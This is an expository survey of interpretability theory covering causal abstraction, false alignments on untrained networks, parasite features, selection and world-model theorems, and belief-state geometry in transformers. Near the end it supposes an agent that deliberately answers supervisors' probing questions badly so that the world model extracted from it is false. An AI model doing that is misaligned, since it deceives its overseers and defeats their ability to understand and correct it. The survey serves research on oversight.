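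A tenfold difference in perplexity amounts to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information per token. For a story of 100 tokens, the concept part gives the actual text a probability at least 10¹⁰⁰ times smaller than the opaque model does. The concept part may still remove much of the uncertainty about each token. Guessing at random among 2,000 tokens leaves about 11 bits of uncertainty per token. If, for illustration, the opaque model's perplexity were 5 and the concept part's were 50, the opaque model would remove 8.6 of these bits and the concept part 5.3, about three-fifths as much. But some of the 5.3 bits would come merely from how common each token is, which is little evidence of what the concepts contribute.

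An extreme case shows why this share matters. Any opaque language model can be treated as the residual and combined with a concept part that always gives every token the same score. The combination meets the formal conditions because the concept part depends on nothing outside the concepts, combines them trivially, and has no effect for the residual to disturb. It is also as accurate as the opaque model, but nobody has learned anything about how it works. Anyone who claims that a model is both accurate and interpretable should therefore report how accurate the concept part is on its own.

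Designers might shrink the gap by adding concepts, since 623 is a small number for predicting text and Steerling-8B has far more. But the third premise requires the user to be able to handle the combination, which gets harder as concepts are added. Added concepts can also restate the prediction instead of explaining it. A bottleneck with 2,000 concepts of the form "the next token is *dog*", one for each token, would have this problem even though it would lose nothing and every concept would be easy to understand.

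The trade-off may still be avoidable. These experiments used tiny models and one automatically generated list of concepts, and a better set might account for most of the model's output in a form that people can follow. On the evidence so far, though, the trade-off has moved inside the model, to how much of the output comes from the concept part and how much from the residual.

### Whether a universal definition is possible

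In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Kevin Murphy wrote that "there is no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be". According to Barbiero and colleagues, his reason is that interpretability depends on the user and the task. They reply that a definition can include the user as a term, just as a definition of legibility can include the reader.

This reply meets the objection as stated. Inference equivariance has the same form for every user, with a different h for each. But the reply doesn't settle whether these are the right conditions, and on that question the programme's history partly supports Murphy. Its three papers define interpretability by one condition, four conditions and three premises respectively. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* calls its definition "not universal", and *The Standard Interpretable Model* leaves open whether its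 premises are exhaustive.

The notation also makes describing the user look easier than it is. Applying the theory requires knowing which concepts a person has, how that person would rank examples by them, and which functions the person can reason about. In the TinyStories experiments, an automatic procedure supplied the concepts, although the experiment with red digits shows that automatic labels can be unreliable. The researchers also chose linear functions as the ones a user can reason about. But a linear map from 623 concepts to 2,000 tokens can have over 1.2 million weights, and Lipton had already warned that a linear model can be too large for anyone to follow. The third premise limits the function's form, but it limits the function's size only if the description of the user includes a limit on effort.

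Barbiero and colleagues argue that once the premises are fixed, researchers can measure without a user study whether a model satisfies them. They accept that such a study could refute the further claim that people can predict or control the model on new inputs. The programme began with that claim, but none of the experiments tests people's predictions. To test it directly, researchers could show one group the start of a story and the model's active concepts, show another group only the start of the story, and ask both to predict the model's next word. They should leave the residual on, since people would use the model that way.

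## When an algorithm counts as an explanation of a network

Someone can predict every answer a model gives and still be wrong about how the model reaches it. The two skull networks, for example, produced the same picture in different ways. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to recover the algorithm that a trained network runs, so they need a test that checks more than outputs. The most developed test is *causal abstraction*, which an algorithm passes if it correctly predicts how the network's output changes when someone overwrites part of the computation midway.

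### Matching interventions

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention fixes some variables by hand and lets the rules compute the rest. The definition has four parts:

- The *low-level model* L is the network, with one variable per neuron.
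- The *high-level model* H is the algorithm, usually with only a few variables.
- The *alignment* gives each variable of H its own group of neurons, and a rule that translates the group's activations into a value of that variable. The groups can't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none.
- The *agreement condition* requires two routes to give the same result. We can intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm.

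In symbols, τ(L after i) = H after ω(i), where τ translates states and ω translates interventions, for every intervention i that the alignment can translate. If this holds, H is a *constructive abstraction* of L. The alignment is part of the claim because agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, 2026).

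The standard example comes from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021). A network receives three digits x, y and z and outputs their sum. We could guess that it adds the first two and then the third, and that some group of neurons holds the partial sum x + y. To test this, we run the network on a *source* input, (4, 5, 6), and record the group's activations. We then run it on a *base* input, (1, 2, 3), but replace the group's activations with the recorded ones before the network finishes. This is called an *interchange intervention*. If the guess is right, the group now holds 9 instead of 3, and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. If the group doesn't affect the output, the output stays at 6.

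A result of 12 would still not show that the group holds x + y. Each source digit here is 3 more than the base digit, so replacing any two of them adds 6. A group that held x + z would also give (4 + 6) + 2 = 12, and one that held y + z would give (5 + 6) + 1 = 12. The source (4, 6, 8) distinguishes the three possibilities, because the result would be 13 for x + y, 14 for x + z and 15 for y + z. To establish the abstraction, we would have to check every pair of inputs, and three digits allow a million pairs. Researchers usually test a sample and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

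Interventions give stronger evidence than a *probe*, a small model that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's activations. A probe can succeed on information that the network stores but never uses. An interchange intervention on that information would not change the output.

Trained networks rarely store a quantity in neurons used only for that quantity. Suppose a layer has two neurons, u = 0.6s − 0.8z and v = 0.8s + 0.6z, where s is the partial sum x + y. The output is −0.2u + 1.4v.

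| Run | s | z | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | −0.6 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 6 | 0.6 | 10.8 | 15 |
| Base with s from the source | 9 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 12 |

Copying only u from the source gives 5.76, and copying only v gives 15.24, so neither neuron alone holds the partial sum. But if we rotate the axes so that 0.6u + 0.8v is one coordinate, that coordinate equals s. Copying that coordinate from the source and rotating back gives 12. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search*, which finds a suitable rotation by training.

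An algorithm usually fits a real network only partly. Geiger, Lu and colleagues studied a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. A model based on BERT, an early transformer, got 88 per cent right and partly matched a tree-shaped logical algorithm. An older kind of network got 46 per cent right and showed no such structure. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They compared five hypotheses about what each layer holds: three separate numbers, one of the three partial sums, or the total. Each hypothesis was only partly faithful to the network.

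### Thousands of readings of one small network

Even if an algorithm scores perfectly, another might score just as well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked for this in networks small enough to list the possibilities. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

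Méloux and colleagues tried the two strategies that researchers use. In the first, researchers start with a *circuit*, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that reproduces its behaviour when everything else is removed, and then look for a way to read each neuron as a logic gate. The network contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each. In the second, researchers start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network that passes the interchange test. The team tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each. In total, over 45,000 explanations met the field's standards, and most of them contradicted one another.

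As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

These totals count the same algorithm separately each time it is mapped to different neurons. That is reasonable for someone who wants to edit the network. For someone who only wants to know which algorithm it runs, the 159 alignments amount to two answers. That still doesn't settle which algorithm the network runs, and Méloux and colleagues could have tried 56 formulas for XOR.

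The task also makes ambiguity likely. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has very little to account for. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as gates were added, up to four. A language model has to do far more with its neurons, which might rule out most rival explanations. However, the counts are too low in some respects, because the researchers interpreted each neuron separately when searching through circuits and, in the larger experiments, skipped the densest circuits. The ambiguity also appeared in a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if it has any.

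### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

The rotation in the addition example is a mild translation. The definition of causal abstraction allows much wilder ones, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the translation, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

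- The possible inputs can be numbered, as all finite texts can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to host the algorithm's variables.
- The network gets the task right.

Roughly, each input leaves a different pattern of activations, so we can give each pattern a two-part code: the value of the algorithm's variable, say x + y, and a label identifying the input. If we replace the first part of the code for (1, 2, 3) with the first part for (4, 5, 6), the new code belongs to no real input. We can therefore translate it into any activation pattern, and because we already know the algorithm's answer is 12, we choose a pattern that makes the network output 12. If the two inputs have the same partial sum, the swap changes nothing, so we need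 the last assumption to ensure that the network's own answer is correct.

Sutter and colleagues concede that the proof amounts to extreme overfitting, and that the third assumption can fail in theory. They therefore tested whether such alignments can be learned in practice, using a flexible neural network as the translation. In one task, a small network receives four objects and decides whether the first pair matches if and only if the second pair does. When the translation was limited to rotations, the fit was much worse in the third layer than in the first, which seems to show where in the network the computation happens. With flexible alignments, the difference disappeared. The most flexible ones also reached over 80 per cent agreement on networks with random parameters, where guessing would give about 50 per cent.

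They then used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. After a text like "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", the model should continue with "Ana". The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to pick one. Flexible alignments matched this algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer alignment fitted the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every stage before and after. An untrained model can't do the task, so the algorithm must have come from the alignment.

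In practice, though, an algorithm that merely copies the first of the four objects did not fit, staying at around 50 per cent under every kind of alignment. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their alignment network, because the information seemed to be present.

### Restricting what counts as a match

Philosophers raised this problem before machine learning researchers did. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, ordinary physical objects implement almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that any claim that a system implements an algorithm depends on which translations we allow. In their example of a translation that looks too permissive, a circuit checks whether the first pair of objects matches, and separately computes the final answer from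 all four objects in a single step. It never checks the second pair alone. But its two results together determine whether the second pair matches, so a suitable translation makes the circuit an implementation of the algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results.

Researchers usually allow only rotations or other linear maps, and there is some evidence for this restriction. Geiger, Harding and Icard list many studies that found variables with linear maps. In 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do. In the experiments on names, linear maps fitted well only once the model was fully trained, as one would hope. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this result favours linear encoding but admit that they can't justify it formally. There is also a circularity, since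 a search that allows only linear maps can't find non-linear encodings.

A linear restriction doesn't remove every false match either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, with an added neuron that records the subject's gender and connects to nothing. Suppose the neuron's value is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and the model writes "is" when the value along its number direction is −1 and "are" when it is 1. Both subjects are singular, so the activations are (−3, −1) and (3, −1). An alignment can choose the diagonal between the two directions as its variable. Copying the diagonal coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's adds 3 to both values and gives (0, 2), so the model now writes "are". Gender then appears to control the verb, even though the added neuron has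 no effect on the model.

A *parasite feature* joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. Distributed alignment search, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, found such features in language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

Another reply is to require that an alignment work on inputs not used to find it. This catches codebooks. Sutter and colleagues' alignments had low accuracy on names that had not appeared in training. Parasite features would probably be harder to catch, because both of the directions they combine are real and may behave the same way in new sentences. Someone would have to check separately that the model itself connects the two directions in normal operation. *Parasite Features* concedes that it is difficult to define when two directions operate independently inside a network.

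A third option is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. For someone who only wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so is enough. This is less reassuring for safety work, because two explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on untested ones, which are usually the inputs that cause concern. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that preferring simpler explanations would solve the problem, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation for using one more neuron.

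### Compositional interpretability

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues think simplicity can be more useful if researchers define it properly. Causal abstraction needs a candidate algorithm before the search begins, whereas their method is meant to break a network into simple parts from which someone could read off an algorithm. They write the framework in category theory. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) had already shown that many versions of causal abstraction are special cases of one categorical definition.

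A model here consists of a wiring diagram and a functor that assigns each box the function it computes. An interpretation has two parts. I_S labels the boxes of the diagram, and I_C describes functions by what they do. The two must agree, so that I_S(f) = I_C(⟦f⟧) for every box f, where ⟦f⟧ is the function f computes. If I_S labels a box "edge detector", someone who studied only the box's behaviour must describe it the same way. An explanation is *compositional* if we can work out what the whole does from what the parts do and how they connect.

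These conditions still allow the label "some mathematical function" on every box. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add *compositional faithfulness*, which requires each label to contain enough detail to rebuild the box's function to within a tolerance ε. They argue that this also guarantees the behaviour of the whole. That is true if ε is zero, but otherwise errors can build up. If each of 20 steps doubles any difference in its input, an error of 0.01 in the first step's output grows to about 5,000 by the end.

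Among the explanations that are faithful enough, the best is the one with the shortest total description,

L(diagram) + Σ L(function in each box) + L(I_C).

The first two terms measure how long the network's description is, and the last measures how hard its parts are to express in human concepts. Under the *parsimony criterion*, redrawing a network to reduce the first two terms improves the explanation only if the last term grows by no more than they shrink.

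The paper works through one calculation, for a linear classifier that uses 64 input features to identify an animal and its colour. The calculation assigns 16 bits to each box or wire and 8 bits to each parameter. The paper has no experiments on trained networks.

| Description | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| A shared step that feeds both answers | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
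| Separate paths for animal and colour | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The final saving of 80 bits comes from deleting one wire and eight weights, which is legitimate only if those weights made almost no difference. The resulting diagram is easier to understand, but we could improve the score further. The step that used to be shared now feeds only the animal answer, and because everything is linear, we could merge the two steps on that path into one table of 64 numbers. The total would drop to 1,136 bits, but the description would omit a step that the network performs. The strict definition of a redrawing forbids this merger because every original box must keep a counterpart. The relaxed version that Gauderis and colleagues propose for practice would permit it because that version compares only the outputs of the whole model.

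Like Kolmogorov complexity, description length depends on the description language. With AND, OR and NOT as the basic gates, "A or B, but not both" takes four gates and "A without B, or B without A" takes five. If "A without B" is also a basic gate, each takes three, so the shortest explanation can change with the choice of gates.

The term L(I_C) is the most promising part of the proposal because it penalizes alignments that take long to describe. An eight-layer network that translates activations into an algorithm's variables would need a very long description, so the false matches on untrained models should score badly. But nobody knows how to compute this term, because it depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues get around this by choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people find easier. They prove that, under this code, compression always improves an explanation.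 However, the proof assumes that the code ranks structures as people would, and finding such a code is most of the problem.

### Placing networks by the algorithm they run

A map could group networks by the algorithm they run. But if we allow unrestricted alignments, every network that solves a task counts as running every algorithm for it, at least under the theorem's assumptions. All these networks would then share one place on the map, so the map would contain no more information than their behaviour.

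Even with restricted alignments, a network may match several algorithms, so a profile of scores seems a more workable way to describe its position than a single point. Researchers could fix a list of algorithms, a class of alignments and a set of inputs, then record each network's interchange accuracy for every algorithm. The GPT-2 study already does something similar when it scores rival hypotheses about addition at each layer. The profile should also include the scores of an untrained network with the same architecture, to show how much of each match the alignment could have produced on its own. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead compares networks through compressed representations, which it also defines by causal abstraction, but its alignments aren't unique either.

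A profile covers only the algorithms that someone thought to list. People also disagree about when two algorithms are the same, which is a problem for profiles too, although graded scores avoid a yes-or-no answer.

It is still unclear whether such a map would predict anything, but testing it on addition would take little compute. Researchers could train many networks to add two-digit numbers and sort them by whether they match an algorithm that carries digits or one that looks up stored answers. They could then train new networks with some pairs of numbers withheld, place these networks on the map using only the remaining pairs, and predict which ones will add the withheld pairs correctly. These predictions would have to be better than predictions based on each network's accuracy on the pairs it was trained on.

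## What good performance implies about a system's internals

Some researchers try to prove that any system that does well enough on a given range of tasks must have a certain internal structure. Such a proof doesn't depend on the system's architecture or training, so unlike a comparison between a network and a list of algorithms, it would also apply to systems that nobody has built.

Computer science already has results like this. Any possible program that sorts by comparing two items at a time will sometimes need three comparisons to sort three items, because three items have six possible orders and two comparisons have only four possible combinations of results.

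### Selection theorems

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, named the approach and set out a research programme for it in *Selection Theorems* (2021). A *selection theorem* identifies a property that natural selection, training or market competition will favour in agents across a broad class of environments. It may prove only that every strategy lacking the property does worse than some other strategy, without describing the selection process.

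The property belongs to what Wentworth calls the agent's type signature, which answers three questions:

- *Representation*: what are the agent's high-level parts, and what mathematical objects describe them?
- *Interfaces*: what does each part take in and put out?
- *Embedding*: how do these parts correspond to the low-level system, such as neurons or code?

A theorem usually assumes some things about a system and derives others. Coherence theorems, for example, concern agents that nobody can exploit. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a pound for each swap around the circle and end up three pounds poorer with the item it started with. The theorems show that any strategy without this kind of avoidable loss is equivalent to maximising expected utility. They represent the agent by a utility function and a probability distribution, both defined over the outcomes of bets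 that the theorem assumes. This representation is purely behavioural, because the agent only has to act as if it had these parts.

Wentworth thinks the existing theorems point to similar conclusions but have gaps, and he expects them to merge into a few fundamental ones. In a review on the same page, the LessWrong user DragonGod compares the programme with the limit on sorting, but doubts that "agent" is the right category, because a language model that has only learned to predict text is powerful yet doesn't fit the usual picture of an agent. This objection is somewhat weaker now that developers build many language models into agents, but it still applies to theorems that assume fixed and complete preferences, which real systems may not have.

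### The world-model theorem

A theorem about bets can assign beliefs to an agent without showing that the agent has learned anything true. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out that a utility function and beliefs might be found to match even an agent that acts at random. They also criticise the good regulator theorem of 1970, which is often cited as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. The theorem shows only that the controller's policy is deterministic, which is also true of a controller that always does the same thing.

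Their own theorem concerns knowledge of the real environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and that the agent always sees the current state. They also assume that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and that the probability P(s′ | s, a) of action a in state s leading to state s′ is fixed. They define a *world model* as a set of estimates of these probabilities with bounded error.

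The simplest goals are to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n such goals has *depth* n, and a composite goal offers a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's composite goal might be to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

The agent must be competent at all goals up to depth n, meaning that its chance of success on each goal is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. For example, if the best agent would succeed 60 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time. The proof also assumes that the agent doesn't choose at random, but it assumes nothing about the agent's architecture, training or rationality.

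Suppose we want to use a robot's choices to work out how often a door opens when the robot pushes it. We tell the robot to push the door ten times and give it a goal with two alternatives: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot's first move commits it to one alternative. If the door opens 30 per cent of the time, the chance of at most two openings is 38 per cent and the chance of at most three is 65 per cent. An ideal robot therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 2 and "at most r" when r is 3. From this switch alone, we can infer that the door opens between 26 and 36 per cent of the time. With 100 pushes, the range is about one percentage point wide. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the complete world model.

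An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point, but only within limits. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where P is the true probability. For P = 0.3, depth 201 and δ = 0.1, this is about 5 percentage points. For δ = 0.9, it is about 14 points. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one can therefore still reveal an accurate model if it does so on deep enough goals.

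The bound is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the same depth of 201 and δ of 0.1 allow an error of 0.0033, more than three times P. The agent might treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible and still meet the competence requirement. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents don't need to learn low-probability transitions. This matters for safety because many of the outcomes people most want an agent to anticipate are rare.

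They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records made them more competent. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) similarly recovered the dynamics of several environments from the values stored by *model-free* agents, which learn the value of actions without building an explicit model. The agents' goals fell well short of what the paper's proofs require.

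Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of a short-sighted agent, one that is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, puts no useful limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not by how much. If one door opens 90 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, it picks the first, and it would do the same if the figures were 51 and 50.

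The policy of an agent with a single long-term aim also contains little information about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that a policy optimal for one reward contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while the environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. An agent needs detailed knowledge when it has to be competent at many different goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that without such competence, an agent's policy is also compatible with models that differ from the true one.

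### Random choices, hidden states and average performance

Real agents often choose at random and rarely see the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that choose at random, the theorem requires δ to be below ½, because tossing a coin between two alternatives always achieves at least half the best possible success rate and reveals nothing about the environment.

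Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for a deterministic agent. We could ask the robot to choose between getting the door open on one push and having it stay shut for several pushes in a row. If the door opens 30 per cent of the time, the probability of three failures in a row is 34 per cent and that of four is 24 per cent. The robot therefore prefers three failures to one opening, but one opening to four failures. From those two choices, we can infer that the door opens between 28 and 32 per cent of the time. With these goals, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

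The result for hidden states covers even agents that can't see anything, because the goals refer to what really happens, whether or not the agent can tell. A blind robot that moves at random will eventually push the door ten times, so it only has to choose the right alternative at the start. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, and that the result might fail if slowness carried a penalty. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. The theorem therefore supports a weaker conclusion about hidden states than its title suggests.

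In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks what an agent has to remember when states are hidden. The agent bets on whether a sequence of actions will lead to a certain observation. Its regret is the proportion of the best possible success rate that it loses, and Nayebi requires this to be low only on average. Suppose an event has an 80 per cent chance. An agent that bets on it 96 per cent of the time wins with probability 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.776. The best possible rate is 0.8, so its regret is 3 per cent. Conversely, a regret of 3 per cent on this bet means the agent chooses wrongly 4 per cent of the time.

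Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but the event has an 80 per cent chance after one and a 20 per cent chance after the other. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both, it must bet the same way after both, and its average regret is 37.5 per cent however it bets. The memory of an agent with lower regret must therefore distinguish the two histories. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also shifts the focus from an agent's choices to its memory.

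Simple bets don't reveal an agent's exact probabilities, because the agent makes the same choice whether an event has a 60 or a 90 per cent chance. Nayebi recovers the probabilities by having the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds. The conclusions depend on the choice of bets, because an agent need not distinguish situations that no task tests. Nayebi also derives persistent variables that track changes in the agent's circumstances and likens them to functional building blocks of emotion. This comparison goes further than the proof supports, since a single stored bit could satisfy the theorem.

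If two variables in the state change together, even an exact table of transition probabilities generally doesn't show which one influences the other. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt covers agents that keep performing well when someone alters the mechanisms around them. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates such a change with a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. An agent that adapted to all such changes would need a causal model, and the theorem shows how to recover that model approximately from the agent's choices.

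### Whether the model must be a readable part

These results don't show that a world model is a separate component that someone could find and read. An engineer could use an accurate model to plan an action for every goal and history, store the actions in a huge table, and then delete the model. An agent that used the table would be fully competent, and the recovery method would extract the right probabilities from its choices. But the table would contain only actions, so the door's 30 per cent would exist only as a pattern across many entries. The person doing the extraction would supply the arithmetic that turns this pattern into a number.

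Such a table would be unrealistically large for an agent that handles all goals. Cifuentes counts on the order of 2²⁰⁰ goals of depth 1 with just two alternatives in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. A network with limited memory has to compress its answers, and learning the transition probabilities is one efficient way to do so. This is a good reason to look for a world model inside a capable network, but it isn't part of the proof by Richens and colleagues, which tests only n goals for each transition. A laptop could easily store a table for those goals.

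Richens and colleagues say their theorem establishes that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also conclude that a capable agent's activations must encode the model, because the policy depends on the activations. This seems right only for activations across many goals, since a network pursuing one goal needs only enough information to choose its next action. Levine makes the related point that the causal theorem leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. Wentworth discusses the general question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internal structure in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022).

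Experiments can find readable models in particular systems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes training probes on the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, as it moved around a grid. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, so the researchers could check whether a bad move made sense given a mistaken map. Unlike the world model in the theorem, this map shows where things are rather than predicting what actions will do.

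Richens and colleagues hope that supervisors could extract world models from agents that know more than the supervisors do. The method examines every combination of state, action and next state, so the number of questions is a serious obstacle. An environment described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ states. The agent must also accept goals in the required form and pursue them competently when questioned. If it deliberately chose badly, the extracted model would be false.

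### Belief-state geometry

For systems that predict sequences, theory can specify both the content and the shape of the internal representation. The theory comes from *computational mechanics*, a branch of mathematics about the structure needed for prediction. Simplex, an AI safety group, applies it to neural networks, with the aim of developing "a principled science of the representations and emergent behaviors of AI systems" (Simplex, 2025).

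The theory starts with a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. For example, one process repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random 0 or 1. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the pattern. An observer who knows the process but not the current state must infer it from the symbols emitted so far.

Suppose the observer begins with a probability of ⅓ for each state. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the random symbol is next. After seeing 1 and then 0, the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to be next. In both cases, the next symbol has a 50 per cent chance of being 0. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 25 per cent chance of being 0 in the second. An observer who kept only the prediction for the next symbol could not tell these two cases apart, so a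 good predictor has to keep track of its *belief state*, the probability it assigns to each hidden state.

If η is the list of these probabilities and the next symbol is x, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting x and moving between each pair of states, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The set of beliefs that an observer can reach forms a definite figure in this triangle. For some processes the figure is a fractal, a shape with detail at every scale.

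In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) computed such a fractal for a process with three states and three symbols, then trained a small transformer to predict the process. They examined its *residual stream*, the list of numbers (64 in this model) that each layer reads and adds to. A linear map from these numbers to the triangle closely reproduced the fractal, which appeared gradually during training. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the map to 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle, so the map had not simply created the shape.

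They also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 when exactly one of the first two is 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs much more closely (R² = 0.95) than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The model had kept information about later symbols, although it was trained only to predict the next one. For this process, the researchers found the complete figure only when they combined the representations from all the layers.

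These experiments meet a demanding standard of prediction because the researchers computed the figure from the process without using the network. Mathematically, an optimal predictor must distinguish beliefs that imply different futures, but those beliefs need not be recoverable by a linear map. That part of the result is an empirical finding about transformers.

A network's architecture affects the geometry of its internal representations. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found in *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that transformers form intermediate fractals that differ from those of an optimal predictor. In the theory, a predictor updates its belief one symbol at a time, whereas attention combines information from many earlier symbols at once. Adding this constraint to the equations explains the intermediate fractals. *Neural networks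 leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) extended the experiments to processes whose most natural hidden states follow quantum or more exotic rules of probability. Although the networks ran on ordinary computers, both architectures tested preserved the predicted relationships between belief states.

Belief states become large when several things vary independently. For five independent processes with three hidden states each, a joint belief has 3⁵ − 1 = 242 free numbers, while five separate beliefs have only 5 × 2 = 10. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that transformers represent the beliefs separately. Each factor had a three-dimensional latent space, and the trained model represented it in a roughly two-dimensional subspace orthogonal to the others. Two dimensions are expected because three probabilities that add up to 1 have two degrees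 of freedom.

There is much less evidence from full-sized language models, because nobody knows the hidden process behind human text and so nobody can compute in advance which shape the activations should form. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for triangles and similar shapes in the activations of large pretrained models. A group of features can produce such a shape without representing any mixture of beliefs, if the features respond to different ranges of one shared variable. Only one cluster of features passed both of the study's main checks, which were whether positions in the shape improved predictions and whether changing them had the expected effect on the model.

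### Natural latents

Two systems might predict the world equally well but divide it into different concepts, which would make it hard for people to understand an unfamiliar AI even if they could read its world model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which translation between their concepts must be possible. It considers two models that make the same predictions about some observable quantities but explain them with different *latent variables*, quantities that the models infer instead of observing.

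A latent variable Λ is *natural* over observations X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose a printer fills each box with tickets of one colour and prints a random number on each ticket. The colour is natural over two tickets from the same box because we can read it from either ticket and, once we know it, one ticket's number doesn't help us predict the other's.

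The theorem is that any latent variable that meets the mediation condition must determine the natural one. Suppose an alien model uses a variable M, such as which machine printed the box and on which day. Given M, the two tickets are independent, but their colours always match. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither can vary, so M must fix the colour. If M is natural too, the same argument shows that the original variable determines M, so the two differ only in their names.

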